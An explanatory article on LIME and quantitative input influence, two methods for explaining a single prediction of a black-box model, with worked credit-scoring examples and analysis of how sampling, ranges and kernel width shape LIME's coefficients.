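# Local surrogate explanations (LIME) and quantitative input influence

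## Explaining one prediction of a model that can only be queried

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) and quantitative input influence (QII), both proposed in 2016, are methods for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model without access to its internals. An analyst changes the inputs, runs the model again and records how the output changes. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model to the recorded outputs. QII, which Datta, Sen and Zick proposed in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replaces inputs with random draws and measures how much a chosen quantity changes.

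People usually want a prediction explained when it is used to make a decision about a person. For example, a lender's software turns down a loan application using a rule that it learned from past loans and that no employee wrote down. The applicant, the lender or a regulator wants to know which parts of the application affected the decision.

### The model and the access to it

Both methods treat a model as a function f that takes a list of inputs x about a case, such as income, debts and age, and returns a number f(x), the score. In a classifier, which sorts cases into classes, the score is the probability of one class, or 1 for yes and 0 for no. The procedure is the same whether f consists of a thousand decision trees or a neural network.

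The analyst needs black-box access, which Datta and colleagues define as complete control of the inputs and full sight of the outputs. Someone who probes a commercial website from outside controls only some of the inputs, sees only some of the outputs and knows little about the other users. QII also requires a dataset of the cases on which the model operates, because it draws its replacement values from them. These methods therefore suit the lender itself, or an overseer with the lender's cooperation, but not a refused applicant, who lacks this access.

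An explanation method that needs only queries is useful even to a lender that owns its model and could look inside it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, point out that a method made for one type of model becomes useless when the firm switches to a better model of another type, and the staff then have to learn a new kind of explanation. A method that needs only queries still works after the change, and it also allows the firm to compare two models on the same case.

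The example from here on is a lender whose model has two inputs, income (high or low) and debts (high or low). The model approves a loan only if income is high and debts are low. Half of all applicants have a high income and half have low debts. The two properties are independent, so each combination covers a quarter of the applicants.

| Income | Debts | Share of applicants | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
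| high | low | 1/4 | 1 (approve) |
| high | high | 1/4 | 0 (refuse) |
| low | low | 1/4 | 0 (refuse) |
| low | high | 1/4 | 0 (refuse) |

The applicant whose refusal needs explaining is in the last row, with a low income and high debts. The example is small enough that anyone can read the rule off the table and check an explanation against it. An analyst with a real model has no such table, only the outputs for the combinations they have tried.

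### One output or the whole model

An attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrate this with a passenger on the Titanic. Their model predicted a 67 per cent chance that she would survive, compared with 32 per cent for passengers in general. According to the attribution, being female accounts for the increase, while travelling third class lowers her predicted chance and being an adult lowers it slightly.

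Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish attribution from interpretability, which is a property of models whose behaviour a person can predict or audit from their structure alone. "Explanation" is a broader term that also covers rules, similar past cases and counterfactuals. They also argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, because it must specify what a case is compared with or what it means for an input to be absent. For example, the Titanic passenger's sex gets a large attribution because she is compared with all passengers, but it would get none if she were compared only with the other women on board.

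Attribution is local, meaning it concerns one case. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) explains why it is limited in this way. A linear model's coefficients are the same for every case, so they describe the whole model. A complex model has no such short summary, but its behaviour around one case may still be easy to describe.

Two other applicants refused by the same lender show the difference. One has a high income and high debts, and the model would approve the application if the debts were lower, so debts account for the refusal. The other has a low income and low debts, and income accounts for the refusal. Both explanations are correct, even though they are opposite and concern the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that an input that matters across the whole model may not matter near a given case, and vice versa. Datta, Sen and Zick found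 an example in a classifier they trained on United States census data to predict income. Marital status had the highest average influence, but for one 27-year-old man who worked in fishing, occupation had the most influence on the low-income classification, and his preschool-level education had little.

The two methods use different elementary statistics to turn queries into an attribution. LIME uses a weighted linear regression. An ordinary linear regression takes a list of cases with their outputs and finds the constant and the coefficients, one per input, that minimize the sum of the squared errors. The weighted version first multiplies each squared error by a weight, so errors on heavily weighted cases count more. LIME gives more weight to altered cases that stay close to the original.

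To estimate the average that QII uses, the analyst repeatedly draws a random replacement value and runs the model, then averages the outputs. For a yes/no output, the result is usually within 0.1 of the true average with 100 draws and within 0.01 with 10,000.

### The model, the world and the next application

"Why did you refuse me?" can be a question about the model, about the world, or about what to do next. Each question needs different evidence, and people often confuse them, including people who build explanation methods.

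When the analyst types "low" into the debts field, leaves income alone and reads the model's output, nobody's actual debts change. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize this by splitting each feature into its true value in the world and the value someone plugs into the algorithm. The two are equal in ordinary use, but they can differ in an explanation because the analyst sets the plugged-in value by hand. The only causal fact needed is that the inputs determine the output, which nobody doubts for a computer program. Janzing and his co-authors add that the QII paper already contained all of these ideas, at least implicitly.

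Querying a model shows how an input affects its score, but not what the input causes in the world. Ribeiro and colleagues introduce LIME with a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and headache support the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Sneezing raises the model's score, but in the patient the flu causes the sneezing, so a pill that stopped the sneezing would lower the score without treating the infection. Similarly, querying the lender's model cannot establish whether high debts make people default, which has to be studied in borrowers.

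Sarpong and Commey caution that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This seems right for causal claims about the world, but it is too strong for claims about the model, at least when a method sets the inputs by hand, because each query is then a small experiment on the program. Some researchers want explanations to reflect causes in the world too. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) does not separate real features from model inputs, and it builds the causal relations among the real features into the attribution. The attribution then no longer describes the model alone, since an input that the model ignores can receive credit because, in the world, it affects another input that the model uses.

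The applicant may also want to know how to get the loan next time, a problem the literature calls recourse. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes her wish to know why the bank said no from her wish to know what she can do about it. A counterfactual explanation, meaning a different profile that the model would have approved, partly answers the first question. In the example, that profile is "high income, low debts". Finding it requires knowledge of the model only, but advice on how to act requires a causal model of the applicant's circumstances, because a real action seldom changes just one input. Income and debts are independent in the toy example, but for most people a better-paid job also pays off debts, so one action changes both inputs. Such a causal model is hard to obtain because observational data alone do not determine it.

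Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, say that counterfactual explanations inform people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". Karimi and his co-authors reviewed more than fifty technical papers on recourse and found that the vast majority produced counterfactual profiles rather than recommended actions. Even good advice can fail later, because the lender may have a new model by the time the applicant returns. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) also points to chance, such as a student's state of mind on the day of a test.

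LIME and QII both explain what the model does. An influence number is a poor basis for advising a person on how to reverse an adverse decision, because it doesn't show whether the person can change a factor, how much effort or money that would take, or what else would change along with it. Datta and colleagues nevertheless list such guidance among the benefits of transparency, saying that an explanation can name the factor in a credit profile that needs to improve.

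### Where the methods came from

Both methods had predecessors. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko, and separately Lemaire and colleagues, published general methods for explaining single predictions. These methods compared the model's prediction with its average prediction when one input varied and the rest stayed fixed. In 2009, Štrumbelj, Kononenko and others replaced this approach with one that considers every subset of the inputs, but it required retraining the model on each subset. The 2010 paper removed the need for retraining, estimated the results from random samples, and proved that they are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint gain among players. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits that paper with bringing Shapley values to the explanation of single predictions.

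Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, at the University of Washington, cite the 2010 paper as earlier work on perturbing inputs and present LIME as the more general framework. They were concerned with whether a model can be trusted. One of their classifiers distinguished Christian from atheist newsgroup posts with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out data, but LIME's explanation showed that it relied partly on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host", and so would fail outside this dataset. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class.

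QII grew out of work at Carnegie Mellon University on discrimination and opaque scoring. In *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), Datta, Datta and colleagues proposed counting how often a change in one input changes the outcome across a dataset. For the example lender, switching income changes the output in the two rows of the table with low debts, which is half of the rows. Switching debts also changes the output in half of the rows. The measure describes the model over the whole dataset and doesn't give an explanation specific to the applicant in the last row.

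The 2015 team tried it on Google's advertising with 1,200 simulated users, who received 32,451 ads. The highest influence on any single ad came from the language setting, for a Spanish-language ad shown only to browsers set to Spanish. The team called the results illustrative.

Anupam Datta and Yair Zick, who wrote the 2015 paper with two others, then developed QII with Shayak Sen. Their 2016 paper criticizes the earlier measure for ignoring how common each kind of case is and for not changing several inputs together. The first criticism is only partly fair, since the 2015 paper sketches a version that weights cases by frequency. The second is central to the example.

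### Which input counts?

The model refuses the earlier applicant, who has a low income and high debts. If only income is set to "high", the model still refuses because debts are high. If only debts are set to "low", it refuses because income is low. Replacing the applicant's income with that of a randomly chosen applicant doesn't help either, since the output is always 0. A test that changes one input at a time therefore gives neither income nor debts any influence. Changing both makes the model approve, but this doesn't show which input matters.

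"Neither" correctly reports that changing either input alone doesn't change the outcome, but it is absurd as an explanation of the refusal. "Both, equally" seems better because the two inputs are interchangeable in the rule and in the population, but it needs a calculation of the total to be divided and each input's share.

The puzzle is older than either method. The lender's rule can be restated as refusing anyone whose income is low *or* whose debts are high, and this applicant meets both conditions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used the same structure to criticize the methods of 2008. If the first 1 in "1 OR 1" is hidden, the answer is still 1, so the first value looks irrelevant, and by the same reasoning so does the second. Their own method begins with both values hidden, when the chance of a 1 is 3/4. Knowing both values raises that chance to 1, and each value receives half of the difference,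 or 1/8.

Datta, Sen and Zick give the example of a classifier that returns yes only for people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, changing either input alone leaves the answer at no, so neither input has any influence by itself. To see how often this happens in practice, they ran 19,537 people through a classifier trained on the census data. For more than half of them, no single input had any influence on the result.

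## How LIME builds an explanation

LIME changes several inputs at once, so it can give both of the refused applicant's inputs some influence. It fits a linear model to altered copies of the case, called perturbed samples. This linear model is a local surrogate, meaning that it imitates the lender's model around one case, and its coefficients are the explanation.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation ξ(x) of a case x as the solution of a minimization problem:

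ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

"Argmin" means the g for which the expression in brackets is smallest. The other symbols are:

- f, the model to explain
- G, a family of models simple enough to show to a person, such as linear models, decision trees or lists of rules
- g, one member of that family, the candidate surrogate
- πₓ, a function that gives each perturbed sample a weight according to how close it stays to x
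- L, the total error that g makes in imitating f, with each error multiplied by its weight
- Ω(g), a penalty for complexity, for example the depth of a decision tree or the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model

LIME chooses a surrogate by minimizing the sum of L, the surrogate's error in imitating the model f near the input being explained, and Ω, the surrogate's complexity. This balances accuracy against readability. A surrogate with a thousand coefficients might imitate f very closely, but no user could follow it, while one with a single coefficient is easy to read but probably wrong.

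The surrogate g and the model f take different inputs. An image classifier takes in every pixel's colour values, and a text classifier may take in word embeddings, long lists of numbers that stand for words. Readers could not interpret coefficients on such numbers. LIME therefore also describes the case as a row of yes/no features x′, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the interpretable representation. A feature is 1 if some recognizable part of the case is present and 0 if it is absent. The case itself is a row of ones, and a perturbed sample z′ has zeros where LIME has changed something. Before querying f, LIME converts z′ back into an input z that f accepts, such as a sentence with some words missing.

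The paper then fixes G as the linear models, and L as a weighted sum of squared errors over all the perturbed samples:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the case and the sample, and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to the case has distance 0 and weight 1. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of σ and 0.02 at 2σ. If σ is very large, all samples count almost equally.

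Ribeiro and colleagues define Ω as a hard limit. The penalty is zero if the surrogate has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Finding the exact optimum would require fitting a separate regression for every set of K features. A review with 60 different words has about 50 million sets of six, so LIME uses a shortcut to select the features.

### The algorithm

1. Divide the case into interpretable features.
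2. Draw N perturbed samples by switching random features off.
3. Convert each sample into the model's own format, run the model and record the output.
4. Give each sample its weight.
5. Select K features and fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the recorded outputs from them.
6. Show the features with the largest coefficients.

For a classifier with several classes, LIME explains each class separately.

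The authors' Python package supports text, images and tables, and steps 1, 2 and 4 differ between them. These are the defaults:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature is 1 if | a word is present | a patch keeps its pixels | an input stays in the case's range |
| To change a feature | delete the word | fill the patch with its mean colour | draw a value from another range |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
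| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 0.25 | 0.25 | √(0.75d) for d inputs |

The package computes the weight as exp(−D²/(2ν²)), where ν is the kernel width in the table. This gives the same weights as the paper's formula when ν equals the paper's σ divided by √2.

### Text: deleting words

For the sentence "I hate this movie", an example from a blog post in the project's code repository, the perturbed samples include "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate". According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021), the released code first draws the number of words to delete, here from one to four with equal probability, and then picks that many words at random. Deleting a word removes every occurrence of it in the document.

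Cosine distance measures the angle between two lists of numbers. The distance between the row of ones and a sample depends only on t, the share of the words that LIME has deleted, and equals 1 − √(1 − t). With the default kernel width, a sample has a weight of 0.87 if it lacks one of the four words, 0.50 if it lacks two, and 0.14 if it lacks three. The empty sentence has a weight near zero. The code sets the kernel width to 25 instead of 0.25 because it multiplies the cosine distance by 100.

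This sentence has only fifteen altered versions, so 5,000 samples cover each one many times. If the classifier only checked for "hate", the regression would reproduce it perfectly, with a coefficient of 1 for "hate" and 0 for the other words. A long review has far more versions than any sample can cover.

The altered text goes through the same processing as any other text. Many classifiers rescale each document's word counts so that every document's vector has the same length. Deleting one word then also changes the values for all the remaining words, and the deleted word's coefficient includes this effect.

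LIME for text only deletes words, so an explanation can only include words that the document contains. If a classifier marks a review as negative partly because it lacks the word "excellent", the explanation cannot show that. By default, the package also ignores word order. A user can set it to treat each occurrence of a word separately, and it then replaces each deleted word with a placeholder.

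A word's coefficient estimates how much the predicted probability would fall if the word were removed. The blog post uses the atheist and Christian newsgroup posts again, this time with a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). The forest gives one newsgroup post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and the header words "Host" and "NNTP" have coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Without both words, the probability should be close to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

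### Images: greying out patches

Deleting a single pixel would hardly change an image classifier's output, and a single pixel means nothing to a viewer. LIME therefore divides the image into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that the default method, quickshift, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position, and groups the points around the places where they are densest. A typical image yields about a hundred superpixels.

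For each perturbed sample, LIME gives every patch an independent 50% chance of keeping its pixels. Otherwise, it fills the patch with the patch's mean colour, or with a fixed colour such as black if the user chooses one. The choice matters because a patch of plain sky looks almost the same when filled with its mean colour. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that such a patch can get a coefficient near zero even if the model relies on it.

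The coin tosses that switch patches on or off also determine how local the explanation can be. In one example image with 72 patches, about 95 per cent of the perturbed samples have between 28 and 44 patches switched off, and their weights lie between roughly 0.3 and 0.7. Samples with only a few patches missing practically never occur, so there are almost no samples close to the original that the kernel could weight more heavily. For text, by contrast, LIME draws the number of deletions uniformly, so one altered document in d lacks just a single word, where d is the number of different words in the original.

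The paper measures distance between images differently, with the ordinary Euclidean distance. Its perturbed images have grey patches.

LIME outputs the picture with a few patches highlighted, usually the five with the largest positive coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues show a photograph of an acoustic guitar that Google's Inception network, an image classifier, labels "electric guitar" with a probability of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" with 0.24. The patches highlighted for "electric guitar" include the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments, so the mistake is understandable.

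### Tables: ranges of values

Because a number in a table cannot be present or absent the way a word can, LIME turns it into a yes/no feature that records whether the number lies in a certain range. LIME cuts each numerical input into four ranges that each contain a quarter of the training data. If the cuts for income lie at 20,000, 30,000 and 45,000 and the applicant earns 29,000, the feature is "income between 20,000 and 30,000". *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) covers this version in detail.

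To create a perturbed sample, LIME picks one of the four ranges for each numeric input at random, with equal probability. It then draws a value from a truncated Gaussian, a bell curve cut off at both ends of the range. The curve's mean and spread come from the training data in that range. LIME draws each input independently of the others, even when the inputs are strongly correlated in the data. For a categorical input such as marital status, LIME draws a value according to its frequency in the training data and sets the feature to 1 if the value matches the case.

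The distance counts the features that have changed. With k changed features, the weight is exp(−k/(2ν²)), so each changed feature multiplies the weight by the same factor, regardless of how much it changed. For this applicant, whose income is 29,000, an income of 21,000 counts as unchanged because it falls in the same range, while 30,500 counts as changed even though it is much closer. Two applicants whose values all fall in the same ranges also receive the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model approves one and refuses the other.

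Garreau and von Luxburg give the default kernel width as √(0.75d). A sample in which every input has changed then has a weight of exp(−2/3), or 0.51, however many inputs there are, so the most distant samples count about half as much as the case itself. They are also far more common than near ones. With ten inputs, the average sample changes 7.5 of them, and only about one in a million stays in the applicant's range on all ten. With these settings the explanation is only loosely local, because it compares the applicant's ranges with the rest of the dataset and gives similar cases only moderately more weight.

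The LIME package documentation gives a slightly different default width, 0.75√d, where d is the number of columns. This is narrower than √(0.75d) and lowers the minimum weight to 0.41. The difference is modest, but anyone who wants to reproduce an explanation should set the width explicitly.

Users can also have the package divide the numbers into ten ranges instead of four, or use a small decision tree to choose cuts that separate the classes well. If they leave the numbers as they are, the package draws values from a bell curve centered on the mean of the data or, on request, on the case being explained.

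Other implementations of LIME use different settings. Garreau and von Luxburg mention one R package that computes new ranges for every case and another that uses no ranges. The image version from the DEEL research project draws 150 samples, measures Euclidean distance and uses a kernel width of 45. A description of a method that uses LIME is therefore incomplete without the software and its settings.

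### The fit in the paper and in the code

Ribeiro and colleagues choose the K features with Lasso, a linear regression that adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A strong enough penalty sets every coefficient to zero. As the penalty weakens, features enter the model, and LIME stops when it has K of them. It then refits those K features by least squares without the penalty, because Lasso also shrinks the coefficients it keeps.

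If the user asks for at most six features, LIME's released code by default uses forward selection, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit. For longer explanations, including the default ten features for text and tables, it fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. Users can choose Lasso instead. The default for the final fit is ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. This pulls coefficients towards zero but rarely makes any of them exactly zero.

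Replacing least squares with ridge regression makes little difference in practice, because the code sets the penalty strength to 1 while the squared errors add up over thousands of samples. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on a linear model with 5,000 samples and compared penalties of 0, 1 and 1,000. They could not distinguish the results for 0 and 1, but the coefficients shrank visibly at 1,000. A very small kernel width can also shrink the coefficients, because most weights are then close to zero and the penalty is relatively large.

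A less obvious difference between the paper and the code is that the code adds a constant term to the surrogate. The paper defines the surrogate as a weighted sum of the features alone, so its output is zero when every feature is zero. In the lender example, whether LIME finds anything depends on the constant.

### The refused applicant

Let z₁ be 1 if a perturbed sample keeps the applicant's low income, and z₂ be 1 if it keeps the high debts. Each input's two values are equally common among applicants, so LIME draws the four combinations equally often. With d = 2, the kernel width is √1.5, or 1.22. Each changed input multiplies the sample's weight by exp(−1/3) = 0.717.

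| Income | Debts | z₁ | z₂ | Weight | Model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.174 |
| high | high | 0 | 1 | 0.717 | 0 | 0.243 |
| low | low | 1 | 0 | 0.717 | 0 | 0.243 |
| high | low | 0 | 0 | 0.513 | 1 | 0.661 |

The best-fitting surrogate is

g = 0.661 − 0.417·z₁ − 0.417·z₂

These coefficients can be calculated by hand. LIME draws the two inputs independently and their weights multiply, so the coefficient of income is the model's weighted average output when income stays low minus the weighted average when it changes to high. If income stays low, the model always refuses, so the average is 0. If income changes to high, the model approves only the samples with low debts, whose share of the weight is 0.513 / (0.717 + 0.513) = 0.417. The coefficient of income is therefore 0 − 0.417 = −0.417. The same calculation with income and debts swapped gives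 −0.417 for debts.

So LIME attributes equal influence to both inputs, while changing one input at a time attributes none to either. LIME detects the influence because a quarter of its samples change both inputs, and the model approves only those samples. Without a constant term, the surrogate's output is 0 whenever z₁ and z₂ are both 0, whatever its coefficients, so it cannot reproduce the approval. Its best fit then sets both coefficients to 0, which matches the three refusals exactly.

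The surrogate outputs −0.174 for the applicant, although the model outputs 0 and a probability cannot be negative. The model approves only if both inputs change together, which a sum of separate effects cannot represent. The regression spreads the resulting error over all four rows, so its output is too low for the applicant and where both inputs change, and too high where only one changes.

These figures assume enough samples to make random variation negligible, so an actual run would differ slightly. Ridge regression with 5,000 samples would change only the fourth decimal place. The narrower kernel width in the package's documentation changes the results more, giving coefficients of −0.391 and a prediction of −0.153.

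### Choosing cases to represent the whole model

A lender cannot judge from a single explanation whether its model is sound in general, and reading one for every past applicant would take too long. Ribeiro and colleagues propose submodular pick, or SP-LIME, which selects a small number B of cases for a person to examine. The selected cases should cover the important features without repeating the same information.

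SP-LIME first computes an explanation for each of n candidate cases and arranges the results in a matrix W. The entry Wᵢⱼ is the absolute value of feature j's coefficient in the explanation of case i. Each feature then gets an overall importance, which for text is

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

A feature that appears in many explanations therefore scores higher than one that appears in a few. The coverage of a set V of cases is the total importance of all features that occur in at least one of the selected explanations:

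c(V, W, I) = sum of Iⱼ over every feature j with Wᵢⱼ > 0 for some case i in V

Suppose there are three candidate cases and all non-zero entries equal 1. The explanations for A and B both contain income and debts, and the explanation for C contains only length of employment. Income and debts each have an importance of √2 ≈ 1.41, and length of employment has an importance of 1. If the user is willing to read two explanations, SP-LIME picks A and C, which cover a total importance of 3.83, over A and B, which cover 2.83.

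Finding the set with the highest coverage is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in reasonable time. SP-LIME therefore uses a greedy procedure that adds the case that raises coverage most at each step. Coverage never decreases as the set grows, and it is submodular, meaning that the gain from adding a given case shrinks or stays the same as the set grows. For functions with these two properties, a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy procedure reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage. The theorem does not guarantee that a person who sees the chosen cases will understand the model.

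Coverage ignores the direction of an effect, which is one reason for doubt. The lender in the example also refused two other applicants. For the one with a high income and high debts, LIME gives income a coefficient of 0.417 and debts −0.583. For the one with a low income and low debts, it gives income −0.583 and debts 0.417. A person checking the model would want to see both explanations, but they contain the same two features, so once SP-LIME has picked one, the other adds nothing to its coverage. The problem is extreme here because the model has only two inputs. It should be milder for a text classifier, where each explanation contains ten words out of thousands.

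The method is incomplete for images because patch 12 of one photograph does not correspond to patch 12 of another, whereas a word is the same word in every document. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by features such as their colours, but do not give the details.

SP-LIME also takes a lot of computation because it has to explain every candidate before choosing. With the package's defaults, it draws 1,000 cases at random and returns five explanations. Each explanation takes 5,000 runs of the model, so explaining all 1,000 cases takes five million.

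### Running time and stated limits

The time needed to explain one prediction depends on the number of samples and how long the model takes to make a prediction, not on the size of the dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues report that explaining a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes. At those speeds, explaining 1,000 candidates for SP-LIME would take up to 50 minutes with the forest and about a week with the network. In the repository's list of planned improvements, the developer calls the image version too slow. The list also includes better ways to sample around a row of tabular data and alternatives to dividing numerical features into ranges.

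The paper names two limits of the method. One is that the interpretable representation may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain it, because the tone belongs to the whole image. Mean-colour replacement adds to the problem because the mean colour of a sepia patch is still sepia. Every perturbed sample keeps the tone, so the model's output barely changes and all the coefficients are near zero.

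The other limit is that a model may be strongly non-linear even near the case being explained, and then no linear surrogate is faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbed samples and reporting the result to the user. They add that this measurement could also be used to choose between linear models and other families of explanation, but they did not pursue this because linear explanations had worked well in their experiments. The package returns such a measure, R², the share of the weighted variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. For the refused applicant, R² is 0.59, even though the lender's rule can be stated in one sentence.

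## What LIME's coefficients measure

Two LIME runs on the same case give slightly different coefficients because each run draws its own perturbed samples. As the number of samples grows, the coefficients converge to fixed values. Garreau and von Luxburg derived those values for tabular data, Mardaoui and Garreau for text, and Garreau and Mardaoui for images. All three analyses follow the default version of the released code, but without feature selection or the ridge penalty. The researchers test LIME on models simple enough that the right explanation is clear, such as linear models, because a method that explained those incorrectly would deserve little trust on a neural network.

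### The limit for tables

Take a table with d numerical inputs, each cut into p ranges, and a kernel width ν. The formula of Garreau and von Luxburg for the coefficient of input j, slightly rearranged, is

βⱼ = pc/(pc − 1) · (Mⱼ − M), where c = 1/p + (1 − 1/p) · exp(−1/(2ν²))

M is the weighted mean of the model's outputs over all perturbed samples. Mⱼ is the weighted mean over the samples in which input j stays in the case's range. The coefficient βⱼ can be rewritten as Mⱼ minus the weighted mean over the samples in which input j leaves that range. It is therefore a difference between two averages, as in the hand calculation for the refused applicant.

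When the width is very large, every sample has a weight of almost 1, c is almost 1, and the formula becomes

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · (E[f | input j stays in the case's range] − E[f])

where E is the plain mean over the perturbed samples. In the running example each input has two equally likely values, so p is 2 and the factor in front is 2. The model approves nobody whose income stays low, and it approves a quarter of all samples. The coefficient of income is 2 · (0 − 1/4) = −1/2, compared with −0.417 at the default width.

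As the width shrinks towards zero, the coefficient tends to the applicant's own output minus the output after changing income alone. Both outputs are refusals, so the coefficient tends to 0. In this limit, LIME becomes equivalent to the test that changes one input at a time, and it misses the joint effect for the same reason.

The large-width formula also holds for images with p = 2, because each patch has an even chance of keeping its pixels. Text needs a correction because LIME first draws how many words to delete, so a sample that keeps one word has probably kept many others. In a long document at large width, a word's coefficient is roughly three times the difference between the model's mean output when that word is present and its typical mean when another word is present. For a classifier that only checks for "hate", the first mean is 1 and the second is about 2/3, which gives "hate"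 the correct coefficient of 1.

The proof for tabular data guarantees these limits only for a very large number of samples. With ten inputs, four ranges and outputs between 0 and 1, it requires about 10²⁰ samples to guarantee an error below 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence. In the experiments, far fewer were enough, and results from the default 5,000 samples closely matched the formula.

### Linear models, unused inputs and sums of models

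If λⱼ is the slope that a linear model applies to input j, LIME's coefficient is

βⱼ = λⱼ · (mean of input j in the case's range − average of its means in the other ranges)

The coefficient is proportional to the model's slope, as one would hope. The earlier cuts at 20,000, 30,000 and 45,000 divide income into four ranges. If the mean incomes in those ranges are 15,000, 25,000, 37,000 and 60,000, and the model adds 0.01 to the score for every thousand, the applicant who earns 29,000 gets an income coefficient of 0.01 · (25 − 37.3) = −0.123. This number compares the applicant's income range with the other three and doesn't measure the effect of an extra thousand.

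For images, a patch's coefficient is likewise the sum, over its pixels, of the model's slope times the difference between the pixel and its replacement. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on a handwritten digit with a model whose slopes were largest in the lower right corner. The patch there was already black and LIME replaced it with black, so its coefficient was zero.

Mardaoui and Garreau studied LIME on text, using linear models whose inputs are TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the document but rare in the collection. LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the word's slope in the model times its TF-IDF value. The factor of 1.36 arises because documents are rescaled to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of those that remain. If the model uses only one word, deleting that word lowers the output by exactly its slope times its value,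 and LIME overstates the drop by about a third. The factor is the same for every word, so it doesn't change their ranking.

If a model doesn't use an input, LIME gives that input a coefficient of 0, apart from sampling noise. LIME draws every input independently, so the other inputs have the same distribution whether a sample keeps the unused input or changes it, and the model's average output is the same in both cases. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this on wine data with a model that didn't use six of the inputs.

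LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each, so its explanation of a random forest is the average of its explanations of the trees. One of Mardaoui and Garreau's test models returns 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They split this rule into products of word indicators and added the explanations of those products. For a large kernel width and a long review, their formula gives "food" a coefficient of about 0.7, each of the other two words about 0.2, and the remaining words almost 0, which seems a fair summary of the rule.

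Small changes to the model also change the coefficients only slightly. Each coefficient is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so if two models never differ by more than 0.01 on any input, each average changes by at most 0.01 and the coefficient by at most 0.02.

### How the ranges shape the result

The linear example also shows a problem with using ranges. An applicant who earns 31,000 falls in the third range, where the coefficient of income is 0.01 · (37 − 33.3) = +0.037. The score rises by only 0.02 between 29,000 and 31,000, but income switches from counting against the applicant to counting in favour. Someone who earns 44,000 also gets +0.037, because LIME gives only one explanation for each cell, meaning each combination of ranges.

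When LIME groups input values into ranges, the surrogate cannot match the model at every case that falls in the same ranges. For a linear model, it returns the model's output at the mean of each range, so it treats everyone who earns between 20,000 and 30,000 as earning 25,000. Narrower ranges reduce this error but make it more likely that a small change in the case crosses a boundary.

The number of ranges can make an input's coefficient zero even when the model uses that input. This happens when the mean of the case's range equals the average of the other ranges' means, however steep the slope. Garreau and von Luxburg demonstrated this with a linear model of ten inputs, all spread evenly between −10 and 10, and a case near the centre. With four ranges, LIME gave coefficients clearly different from zero. With five, the case was in the middle range on every input, and all ten coefficients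 fell to about zero. A zero coefficient therefore doesn't show that the model ignores an input, although an ignored input does get a zero.

### How the kernel width shapes the result

For a linear model the default weights make the width irrelevant to the coefficients. For other models the width can change the sign.

Suppose a second lender's model scores applicants with high debts at 0.3 if their income is low and 0.1 if it is high, and applicants with low debts at 0.2 if their income is low and 0.8 if it is high. The applicant again has a low income and high debts. Changing only income to high lowers the score by 0.2, so the low income seems to help. When debts are low, the same change raises the score by 0.6. A narrow kernel gives most of the weight to the first comparison, while a wide one weights both almost equally.

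| Kernel width | Income coefficient, first lender | Income coefficient, second lender |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | −0.119 | 0.105 |
| 1 | −0.378 | −0.102 |
| 1.22 (default) | −0.417 | −0.134 |
| 3 | −0.486 | −0.189 |
| very large | −0.500 | −0.200 |

All the values for the second lender are correct averages, but they measure different things, and LIME's output doesn't show which one the coefficient measures at the chosen width.

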